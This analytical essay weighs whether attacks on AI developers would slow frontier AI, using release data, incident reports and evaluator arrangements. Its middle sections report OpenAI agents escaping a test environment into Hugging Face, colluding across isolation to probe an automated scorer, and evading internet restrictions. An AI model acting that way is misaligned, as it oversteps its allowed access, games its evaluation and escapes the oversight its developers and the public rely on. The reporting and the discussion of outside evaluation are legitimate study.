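The largest recent advance in AI gives an idea of how long rivals take to match a leading company. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best scores have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models of the older kind. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched the first reasoning models 130 days after their release, and Google and Anthropic had their own by the end of February 2025. OpenAI had already shown that the method worked, and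 rivals might have taken longer without that example.

### How quickly rivals catch up

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

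Those figures make companies look more interchangeable than they are, because a model often loses first place to a newer one from the same company. Ten of the 13 reasoning models that Epoch AI lists as setting a record between September 2024 and June 2026 came from a single company. A fairer measure is how long it took another company to match each of those ten. Based on the scores and dates in the list, this took between six weeks and seven months, with a median of about three and a half months. That is still short, but it is twice the median time a model held first place.

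Some of the followers release open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, so people can keep running them even if the company that made them closes. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. The gap may be wider for some purposes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. One comparison using private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for, found a gap almost twice as large as the gap on public tests.

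Every developer that has led the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. This suggests that if every American developer stopped, say because Congress banned the work, Chinese developers would reach the same point some months later, or later still if they depended heavily on copying American ones. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban for this reason.

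### A worked example

In September 2026 the best models from the two leading developers scored about 167 and 165 on Epoch's index. Suppose the leader closed overnight and took everything it had built with it. The best remaining model would be 2 points lower, and at 14 points a year the others would make up the difference in

$$\frac{2}{14} \times 52 \approx 7 \text{ weeks}$$

The estimate depends on three uncertain assumptions: that the scores are accurate, that unreleased models are as close together as released ones, and that the remaining companies keep to the old pace. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a measured gap of 2 points could be 5 points or zero.

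The pace of the remaining companies matters more. They might slow down because they copy the leader or feel less pressure to compete. They might also speed up by hiring the leader's staff and buying the chips it would have used. For example, suppose dangerous AI lies 28 points above the September leader, which is two years away at the usual pace.

| Assumption | Effect on arrival |
|---|---|
| Gap of 2 points, pace unchanged | 7 weeks later |
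| Gap of 5 points, pace unchanged | 19 weeks later |
| Gap of 2 points, the others slow down by 10% | 20 weeks later |
| Gap of 2 points, the others speed up by 5% | 2 weeks later |
| Gap of 2 points, the others speed up by 10% | 3 weeks sooner |

The 28 points are invented, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A lasting change of pace, whether faster or slower, can matter more than the initial setback.

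The September figures are already out of date. Epoch's trend line reaches about 168 by mid-November, and the ranking of the top models has changed. A second index, by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 level in early September. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that by 17 November a newer version of that index had Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 on the same version, so within eleven weeks three companies had models that scored higher than September's joint leader.

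If the top score rose from about 57 to 65 in that time, the new leader's 3 points equal about four weeks of progress. This estimate is cruder than the one from Epoch's index because it bases the rate of progress on a single burst of releases.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has also paused some of its own work. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that OpenAI then slowed development of its most advanced models, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release.

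Other companies kept releasing models. Epoch lists new ones from xAI, Google and DeepSeek on 12 and 13 August alone, though none set a record. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its score of about 167 was slightly above Epoch's trend line. The pause had no visible effect on progress at the frontier, but OpenAI had presumably done most of the work on GPT-6 Astra before the pause.

The second pause was broader. In late September OpenAI said it had stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around a restriction on internet access. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 that month, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted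 access, on 30 September. By mid-November, according to Mynavi News, Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests and Gemini 4 Carbon had beaten it on Artificial Analysis' overall index.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after it had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Whether the new model had caught up with Claude Fable 5.2 depends on the test. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claims a 5.5-point lead on a test of multistep professional work, while Artificial Analysis puts the model 3 points behind.

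This is good evidence that frontier AI keeps advancing when one leading company holds back. It is weaker evidence about losing a company for good, because OpenAI kept its staff, money and computers and later resumed work. Its rivals must also have started their autumn models well before the pause, so their releases don't show that they sped up to take advantage of it.

### Computing power

Yudkowsky's argument is weakest on hardware, which he himself says is what limits AI. An engineer can change employers in a week, but specialised computing equipment is slow to make and comes from fewer sources than talent does. Rivals can buy a bankrupt company's chips, but not chips that have been destroyed.

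The best evidence of how a hardware shortage affects AI development comes from a lawful one. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, yet Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, a level that an American model had passed four months earlier. Chinese developers might well be closer without the restrictions, so a shortage probably does slow developers down, but it is hard to tell how much of the average seven-month lag it explains.

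A government has enforced that restriction on a whole country for years, with help from allies. A saboteur would destroy a small part of the world's equipment once. The owners would have strong reason to replace it and guard it better, and governments that see AI as strategic would have reason to help them pay. States can control hardware more easily because it comes from few sources, but a private person still couldn't keep it scarce.

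It also makes a treaty feasible. The draft treaty published by Yudkowsky's organisation would gather the chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were. Owners who feared attack would have a reason to scatter their equipment and keep its location secret, and any country that wanted to cheat would have a plausible excuse for secrecy. No one has tested this prediction, but it assumes only that owners would take ordinary precautions.

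### Is a short delay worth having?

A commenter in one online discussion argued that disruption only has to slow AI companies down, not stop them, because even a few weeks might matter if diplomats used them to agree on a ban. Someone replied that a very successful cyberattack might gain a week but would set diplomacy back by years. Neither offered evidence, but a simple calculation shows what each would have to prove.

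Suppose a treaty is equally likely to arrive at any moment, dangerous AI is *T* years away, and an attack delays it by *d* years. The attack gives the treaty more time, but if it also costs the cause political support, it makes the treaty less likely to arrive in any given month. The two effects cancel if the treaty's chances at each moment fall by

$$\frac{d}{T + d}$$

and if they fall by more than that, the attack has done net harm.

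| Delay | Break-even fall, danger 2 years away | Break-even fall, danger 6 months away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1% | 4% |
| 7 weeks | 6% | 21% |
| 15 weeks | 13% | 37% |

If a treaty has a 10% chance of arriving each year and a danger is two years away, the treaty has a 19% chance of arriving in time. Delaying the danger by seven weeks raises this to about 20%, but the gain disappears if the yearly chance falls from 10% to 9.4%.

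Delay looks better when the danger is close, and a desperate person could fairly cite the right-hand column. But with six months left, the same treaty has only about a 5% chance of arriving in time, and seven more weeks would raise that to 6.5%. The lower two rows also assume that an entire leading company disappears along with everything it has made, which no lone attacker could cause. A week's delay is a more realistic estimate for one attack, and even that is too high if the attack disrupts no research.

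Nobody has measured how far an attack would lower the chance of a treaty. The riots in Barcelona reduced support for a largely peaceful movement by about 12 percentage points. Support for a movement is different from the chance of a treaty, and the riots involved far more people than an attack by one man, but it is easy to believe that an attack would lower that chance by 1%.

The harm from an attack may also outlast the delay it causes, because companies rebuild. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which scored about 133 on Epoch AI's index, nearly 12 points below the best model at the time. Meta then hired a new team to start again, and a year later its Muse Spark scored 152.6, 6 points below the best. Meta had plenty of money and computers throughout, so a company that had lost its equipment would need longer.

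The calculation leaves out technical AI safety research, which would also benefit from extra time. The size of that benefit depends partly on whether researchers could still work with the most advanced systems after an attack. A voluntary pause avoids that problem. OpenAI's autumn pause delayed a release by a few weeks without setting back the people campaigning for a treaty.

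## Costs to cautious developers and to safety researchers' access

The effect of an attack depends on which company falls behind, as well as on how many weeks of delay it causes. If that company takes more precautions than its rivals, the attack could make a catastrophe more likely even if it slowed the whole field. Safety researchers might also lose access to the newest models after an attack, because that access depends mostly on companies choosing to grant it.

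### Why the cautious might lose most

An attack frightens everyone at a company, but it gives one more reason to leave to employees who already suspect that the company is building something lethal. They are closer to leaving than colleagues who regard AI as ordinary software. Some safety researchers, such as Jacob Coxon, have resigned over the dangers of AI.

Employees who take extinction seriously may instead be the last to leave, if they joined because they think the company would be more dangerous without them. Even if they were clearly more likely to leave than their colleagues, the makeup of the staff would change only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of a company's 1,000 employees take extinction seriously, and an attack drives out 10% of them but only 5% of the others. Their share of the staff falls from 20% to about 19%. The loss would matter much more if the people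 who left were the few who run the safety tests.

A company that closes its offices to outsiders can reduce outside scrutiny only if it had been letting independent researchers work there.

Developers in other countries are largely out of an attacker's reach and would carry on. A setback confined to American companies would narrow their lead over Chinese ones. This would be harmful only if the foreign developers are less careful, which isn't obvious.

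An invented example shows how these effects could raise the total risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the cautious developer leads and 20% if anyone else does. If the cautious developer has a 60% chance of leading, the total risk is

$$0.6 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 14\%$$

If an attack cuts the cautious developer's chance of leading to 50%, the total risk rises from 14% to 15%. To make up for that, the attack would have to reduce risk in some other way. For example, if it delayed everyone and researchers used the time to make AI safer, they would have to cut the risk by about 7%, whichever developer led, just to get back to 14%.

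By the same arithmetic, if an attack set back only the less careful companies and raised the cautious one's chance of leading to 70%, the total risk would fall to 13%. But the attacker would have to know which company was the cautious one, and informed people disagree about that. The attack would also have to harm only the companies he meant to harm. If the whole industry responded by shutting out its inspectors, and both risks rose by two points, the total would return to 15%. Someone who acts on his own ranking of the companies is also exposed to the unilateralist's curse, because he may be the person who has most misjudged them.

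### The threats recorded so far

The fullest account of threats against AI companies' staff is The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, published in July 2026 and based partly on police records. On 15 April, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man got into the lobby of Anthropic's San Francisco office carrying an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest.

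Police records from April also describe online threats against the children of Anthropic employees. The man accused of posting them had applied for a job there under a false name. He claimed that the company had stolen his work and presented the threats as punishment, but said he had "no actual desire to physically harm anyone". In June, an Oklahoma man who couldn't reach a person to ask for a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) reports another case, from August, in which a user told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the police and banned his account, and he later said he had been joking.

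OpenAI has fewer recorded incidents, but they include the one serious attempt to hurt someone, the attack on Altman's home. Fortune (2026) also reports that in November 2025 staff were told to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack them at the company's San Francisco offices.

These cases show no sign that attackers single out cautious developers. The two Anthropic threats with a clear motive were about a refund and allegedly stolen work, so safer AI would not have satisfied either man. Anthropic appears more often than OpenAI, but that may be because it keeps track of people whose behaviour worries it and reports some of them to the police. The document that prosecutors say Altman's alleged attacker was carrying advocated killing AI executives and investors, a category that includes those at cautious companies. Companies outside the AI race also face hostility. People stop outside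 a café run by Corgi, an AI insurance firm, to shout about rents and water.

Liferaft, a firm that monitors threats for large companies, told the Journal that online threats against AI chiefs and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May, then fell somewhat in June. The increase is large, but the starting number is unstated, and few online threats are carried out. So if cautious developers do suffer most, it will be because of how companies and their staff react, not because attackers prefer to target them.

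#### What the threats have cost

The financial cost of security is minor. According to Lin, Anthropic spent $2.75 million in 2025 to protect its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and $1.29 million to protect his sister Daniela, the company's president. Meta spent or set aside about $22.5 million for Mark Zuckerberg's security that year, so the burden doesn't fall especially on companies with a reputation for caution. All of this spending also predates the attack of April 2026.

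The effect on what people say could matter more. The Journal found that some technology leaders now keep quiet about AI to avoid attention, and that some who used to warn about job losses now talk about benefits instead. If executives who warn of extinction did the same, the movement would lose some of its most useful witnesses. That hadn't happened by the autumn. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman spoke in July of a "need" to slow AI and that Amodei called for a slower pace in September.

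Relations with campaigners may already have suffered. The American Prospect reported in September, from job postings and interviews with security officials, that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development, covering protests near its property and designed to predict incidents. Anthropic didn't answer the magazine's questions, though a spokesman had told the Journal that the company tracks "concerning behavior" to catch escalation early. A company can reasonably watch people who threaten to shoot its staff, but monitoring peaceful protesters too gives them a reason to distrust it. Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024, so the April attack can't be the only cause.

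### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how an automated scorer would mark their work. The evidence included some 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, which outsiders could not have read without OpenAI's consent.

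The investigation depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The company planned for two days on site, then invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. It decided which dates they could cover, and it could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models.

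In a footnote to the report, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, because they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They stand by their conclusions. But if investigators have to consider companies' goodwill when choosing their words, a violent attack by someone who claimed to share their fears could plausibly damage that goodwill more than any report.

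This investigation is finished, and METR wants such work to become routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by major developers' agents and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that by October METR was also investigating cases in which Anthropic's models had got into outside organisations' systems.

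The goodwill at OpenAI has declined, for reasons unrelated to violence. In the autumn the company fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputes his account.

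### Testing by the UK government

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), in May 2025 it began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, working with the company weekly and using tools unavailable to the public. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* notes that Anthropic had already let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the British and American institutes, METR and Apollo Research among the outsiders who help it check key risks.

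OpenAI's agreement with the institute is voluntary, so either side can end the testing. Neither company appears to have withdrawn. This form of access would probably survive an attack better than any other. A company that feared for its staff would be unlikely to suspect British officials of sympathising with the attacker, and it would have reason to stay on good terms with a government whose police and intelligence services it might need.

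### Embedded evaluators

The most ambitious form of access began in September 2026, when Amodei promised in an essay to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic. The company said they would have access comparable to an employee's. Altman quickly made the same promise for OpenAI. At the end of the month, the White House accord encouraged AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but like the companies' promises, it is voluntary.

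Anthropic has mostly done what it promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

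Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was a more doubtful choice. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* covers all four.

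| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control (six people, four months) | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
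| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (six weeks) | Can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This falls well short of what Altman promised. Zvi is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but points out that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list contacts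 Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

By late November 2026, the commitment remained in place at Anthropic and, in a weaker form, at OpenAI. At both companies it depends on the chief executive continuing to want it, on public pressure and on money. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, and most evaluators are small nonprofits dealing with some of the richest companies in the world.

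### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories want governments to be able to slow the work later if AI systems start improving themselves faster than people can manage, but the statement doesn't call for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories argue that no single company or country can slow down alone.

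akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list from the first day, counts 1,134 people, and the total later passed 1,200. On the first day, 267 of them, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously.

A letter like this depends on staff feeling safe enough to disagree with their industry, and the anonymous signatures suggest that some already don't. After an attack, colleagues might well be less patient with someone who said their work could kill everyone. The letter still stands, and no attack has made it harder to sign. The agreement between the United States and China to hold a dialogue on AI is a step towards what the letter requests, but a dialogue can't slow anything down by itself.

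### Have the attacks closed any doors?

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that violence will make companies cancel audits and silence insiders. Signs of this might have appeared after April 2026, but the public record mostly shows the reverse. METR's *Featured Research* lists a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports on 8 May and a wider report on frontier risks, also produced in partnership with companies, on 19 May. The employees' letter, the Hugging Face investigation and the embedded evaluators all followed.

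Companies that did restrict access usually cited confidentiality. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Commercial secrecy has evidently limited outside scrutiny more than violence has.

This is some evidence against the prediction, but it comes from a single attack in April that injured nobody at the companies. That summer, the Hugging Face incident, which involved OpenAI's own models, gave the company a strong reason to let investigators in. Without that incident, the attack might have had a more visible effect. A killing, or several attacks in a row, could also have a different effect.

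Informal arrangements are probably most at risk, such as an evaluator's conversations with employees whom the company hasn't approved for such contact. In the filing for its stock market listing, as Lin quotes it, Anthropic already treats the two kinds of danger together, saying that public attention has increased "physical and informational security risks". A security team that handles both could easily respond to a threat against staff by tightening the rules on who may talk to whom.

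### Is the inside game worth protecting?

The *inside game* means seeking safer AI by working in or with developers and governments rather than pressuring them from outside. Some campaigners who want frontier development stopped think this approach mainly serves the companies. In their view, evaluators make a reckless industry look responsible, cautious employees contribute talent and help people in the industry feel they are acting ethically, and no frontier developer is careful enough to deserve protection.

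Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent inquiry wouldn't let OpenAI decide much of what it covers or offer each assessor different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Critics in CNBC's report compare the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. One commenter on the Hugging Face report said that OpenAI had demanded extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for having an independent investigation. He wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access air crash investigators have, and wanted the law to require it if they refused.

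Anthropic's reputation for caution is also open to dispute. It warns of catastrophe while building more powerful models, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that critics of the leading companies hear such warnings as hypocrisy or marketing. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions, and overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up a great deal before it is fully automated.

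That review also counts against the dissenters. METR depends on Anthropic for access but still published an unfavourable verdict, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. The Hugging Face report gave the public, including people who want OpenAI closed, details they could hardly have got any other way. Working with the companies produces information, but it is less clear whether it makes them behave better, and the dissenters may be right that it doesn't do so nearly fast enough.

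If they are right, the argument about cautious developers becomes a much weaker objection to violence. If the risk in the invented example is 20% whichever company leads, it stays at 20% after an attack that makes the "cautious" company lose its lead. Losing some ineffective audits also makes little difference.

But removing one drawback of an attack doesn't create a benefit, and the risk in that example is still 20%. Even if no AI company is good, an attack would still leave other companies to carry on the work, risk turning the public against the cause, and wrong the people it hurt.

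The dissenters also need people inside the companies for their own plans. A researcher who resigns in protest and explains why, as Coxon did, gives the public a reason to worry about AI, but if a researcher leaves because she is afraid for her children, people will have reason to worry about activists instead. Anyone who wants compulsory inspection in place of voluntary access needs legislators, regulators and courts. A court can order a company to hand over documents that no embedded evaluator would be allowed to see. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

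## Case reports: threats and attacks on AI developers, and what followed

If violence damages the cause of AI safety, some of the damage should be visible by now. In November 2025, a co-founder of Stop AI disappeared after allegedly giving up on nonviolence, and five months later somebody attacked Altman's home. Critics blamed the movement after both incidents. The other predicted harms are harder to find, and some apparent reactions to the attack began before it.

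### A co-founder leaves Stop AI

Sam Kirchner and others founded Stop AI because they found PauseAI too tame. PauseAI doesn't let its volunteers block streets, whereas Stop AI members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. Kirchner often said in public that he was committed to nonviolence. Friends found him hot-headed and thought he was distressed by his belief that AI would soon kill everyone, including his sister.

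On 16 November 2025 Kirchner fell out with other organisers over the wording of a protest message. Matthew Hall, who had recently become Stop AI's leader, says that Kirchner demanded access to the group's funds that evening and punched him several times when he refused. Hall says that Kirchner apologised the next morning but no longer thought nonviolence was working. According to City Journal's account of Stop AI's public statement, Kirchner wanted the money for a weapon, and other members feared he would use it against people at AI companies.

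Stop AI expelled Kirchner and called the police. When he missed a court hearing a few days later, members went to his flat, found it unlocked and empty, and warned the police and the companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November. Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* quotes an internal message saying that a Stop AI activist had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Someone also reported a man making threats near one of the offices, but it is unclear whether the man was Kirchner. No attack followed, and Fortune (2026) reports that Kirchner was still missing in April.

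Stop AI is one of the most confrontational groups in the movement, yet by Hall's account its members called the police the day they heard that one of their founders had changed his mind about violence. This counts against the critics' claim that anyone who really expects extinction must favour violence.

Reporting Kirchner didn't protect Stop AI. The group's defendants had invited reporters to hear from them and AI experts on the courthouse steps at 8 a.m. on 21 November, before their trial for blocking OpenAI's doors. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes the invitation, in which Kirchner says that letting OpenAI build superintelligence is "equivalent to allowing the murder" of people he loves. The news that morning was instead about his disappearance and an office lockdown. Fortune says that Stop AI's momentum "unraveled" after he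 disappeared.

That fits the prediction that crime stories crowd out the arguments, and it happened without an attack on anyone in the industry. But the group had other troubles. Its members were already arguing about how gloomy to sound, and in December another defendant, Guido Reichstadter, went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

### The attack on Altman's home

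Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home early on 10 April 2026, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. The fire damaged an outer gate, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested him at the headquarters.

The suspect was carrying a document that described AI as a threat to human existence. In the passages quoted in The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO*, the writer says that if he is going to call on others to kill, he must lead by example. If the document is the suspect's own, he apparently hoped for imitators. The writer doesn't ask for a law or treaty in those passages, so people could easily conclude, as Abrahms's theory predicts they would, that the attacker simply wanted AI executives dead.

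His links to organised campaigning are slight. According to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), PauseAI told the authorities that he had never been a member but had posted several times on its Discord forum two years earlier. The evidence of a link to Stop AI is weaker and consists only of hearsay that the group rejected his interest in violence.

He still appears to have acted alone, though he may have had help. SFist's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

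#### The court case

Moreno-Gama faces separate state and federal charges. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson (Rodriguez, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). Prosecutors accuse him of trying to kill a security guard as well as Altman. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, and the two federal charges carry maximums of 10 and 20 years (El Nuevo Día, *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI*, 2026). Officials said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism.

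Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes a defence statement that calls the attack on Sam Altman "a property crime at best". The defendant's lawyer accuses prosecutors of exaggerating the case to please a billionaire. The district attorney replies that the attack was targeted and that she would charge it the same way whoever the victim was. Activists have a similar dispute, with less at stake, about whether property damage is violence.

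His lawyer also says he was suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but that the defence had stopped seeking it by 8 July. That day, a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors would have to show they had enough evidence for a trial.

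The FBI describes the attack as planned, which does not rule out mental illness. If the defendant was psychotic, his case is weaker evidence of how fear of AI affects people in general. Abrams's suggestion that apocalyptic talk makes people more tolerant of extreme acts could still be true of him, since someone who is ill may be especially susceptible to such talk, but one case is not enough to settle the question.

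#### Two shootings that should not be added

Early on the Sunday after the attack, someone fired a shot from a moving car outside Altman's home. The Advocate reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge (firing a gun carelessly). Nobody has shown that they were aiming at Altman or his house, or that they cared about AI.

A shooting in Indianapolis arose from a dispute about a data centre. People object to data centres for many reasons, including noise, water use and electricity bills, and someone with those complaints might be happy for the same data centre to be built in another state. A list of attacks on AI has three entries if it includes both shootings, but only one if it leaves them out. A trend drawn from all three would look alarming, but it would mostly reflect how the shootings were classified.

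### Who got the blame

OpenAI's Chris Lehane connected the attack with the movement's rhetoric. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, and the policy writer Dean Ball also put some of the blame on the movement. Of the three reactions, Krishnan's matters most to the argument that violence would backfire, because the movement needs the government's help to get the laws it wants.

Altman's reaction was milder. That night he posted a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it might deter the next attacker, and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", apparently referring to an unflattering magazine profile of him. According to SFist, he also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern. He asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics but did not treat everyone who feared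 AI as an accomplice.

Critics did blame the movement, as its members had predicted, but it is less clear how much the attack added. Techdirt was criticizing "AI doomers" before either episode, and used Kirchner's disappearance in the same way five months before the attack on Altman's house. The attack gave these critics a better example of something they already believed. It would have done more damage if it had turned sympathetic people against the movement, but there is little sign of that among prominent people.

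### Predictions and outcomes

The table compares the main predictions with what had happened by the autumn of 2026.

| Prediction | What happened | Did the attack cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| The movement gets the blame | An OpenAI executive, a White House adviser and hostile writers blamed its rhetoric | Largely, though the complaint is older |
| Staff close ranks and dissent dries up | More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier" | The prediction failed, at least in public |
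| Companies tighten security | Anthropic advertised for an intelligence specialist in August | Perhaps in part |
| Companies watch activists | Anthropic tracks protests near its executives | It began earlier, but may have grown |
| Companies shut out evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI let more of them in | The prediction failed |
| Governments turn against the movement or speed up the race | Washington set up a task force and a voluntary accord, and agreed to a dialogue with China | Officials mostly cited what AI systems had done |
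| Donors, banks and web hosts drop safety groups | No case seems to have come to light | Impossible to tell |
| Others praise or copy the attacker | Some people cheered online, and threats rose | Unclear, since the rise is measured from February |

The attack also didn't slow AI development. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed misbehaviour by its own models, and rival companies kept releasing new ones. Around the start of September, Anthropic advised all its staff to work from home, but The American Prospect attributes this to a pay dispute in which the guards at Anthropic and OpenAI had authorised a strike.

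Liferaft's sevenfold increase in threats runs from late February to May, which includes about six weeks before the attack. Some of those threats could have been a response to the attack, but we can't separate them from a rise that was already under way using a total for the whole period.

### Is Anthropic's monitoring a reaction to the attack?

In September, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) was one of several articles that took up the Prospect's investigation. The investigation's strongest document is the August job advertisement for an intelligence specialist, paid $180,000 to $230,000, who would track threats "including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism" and foreign states targeting AI companies. A lawful protester could reasonably object to activism being listed as a threat alongside terrorism and crime.

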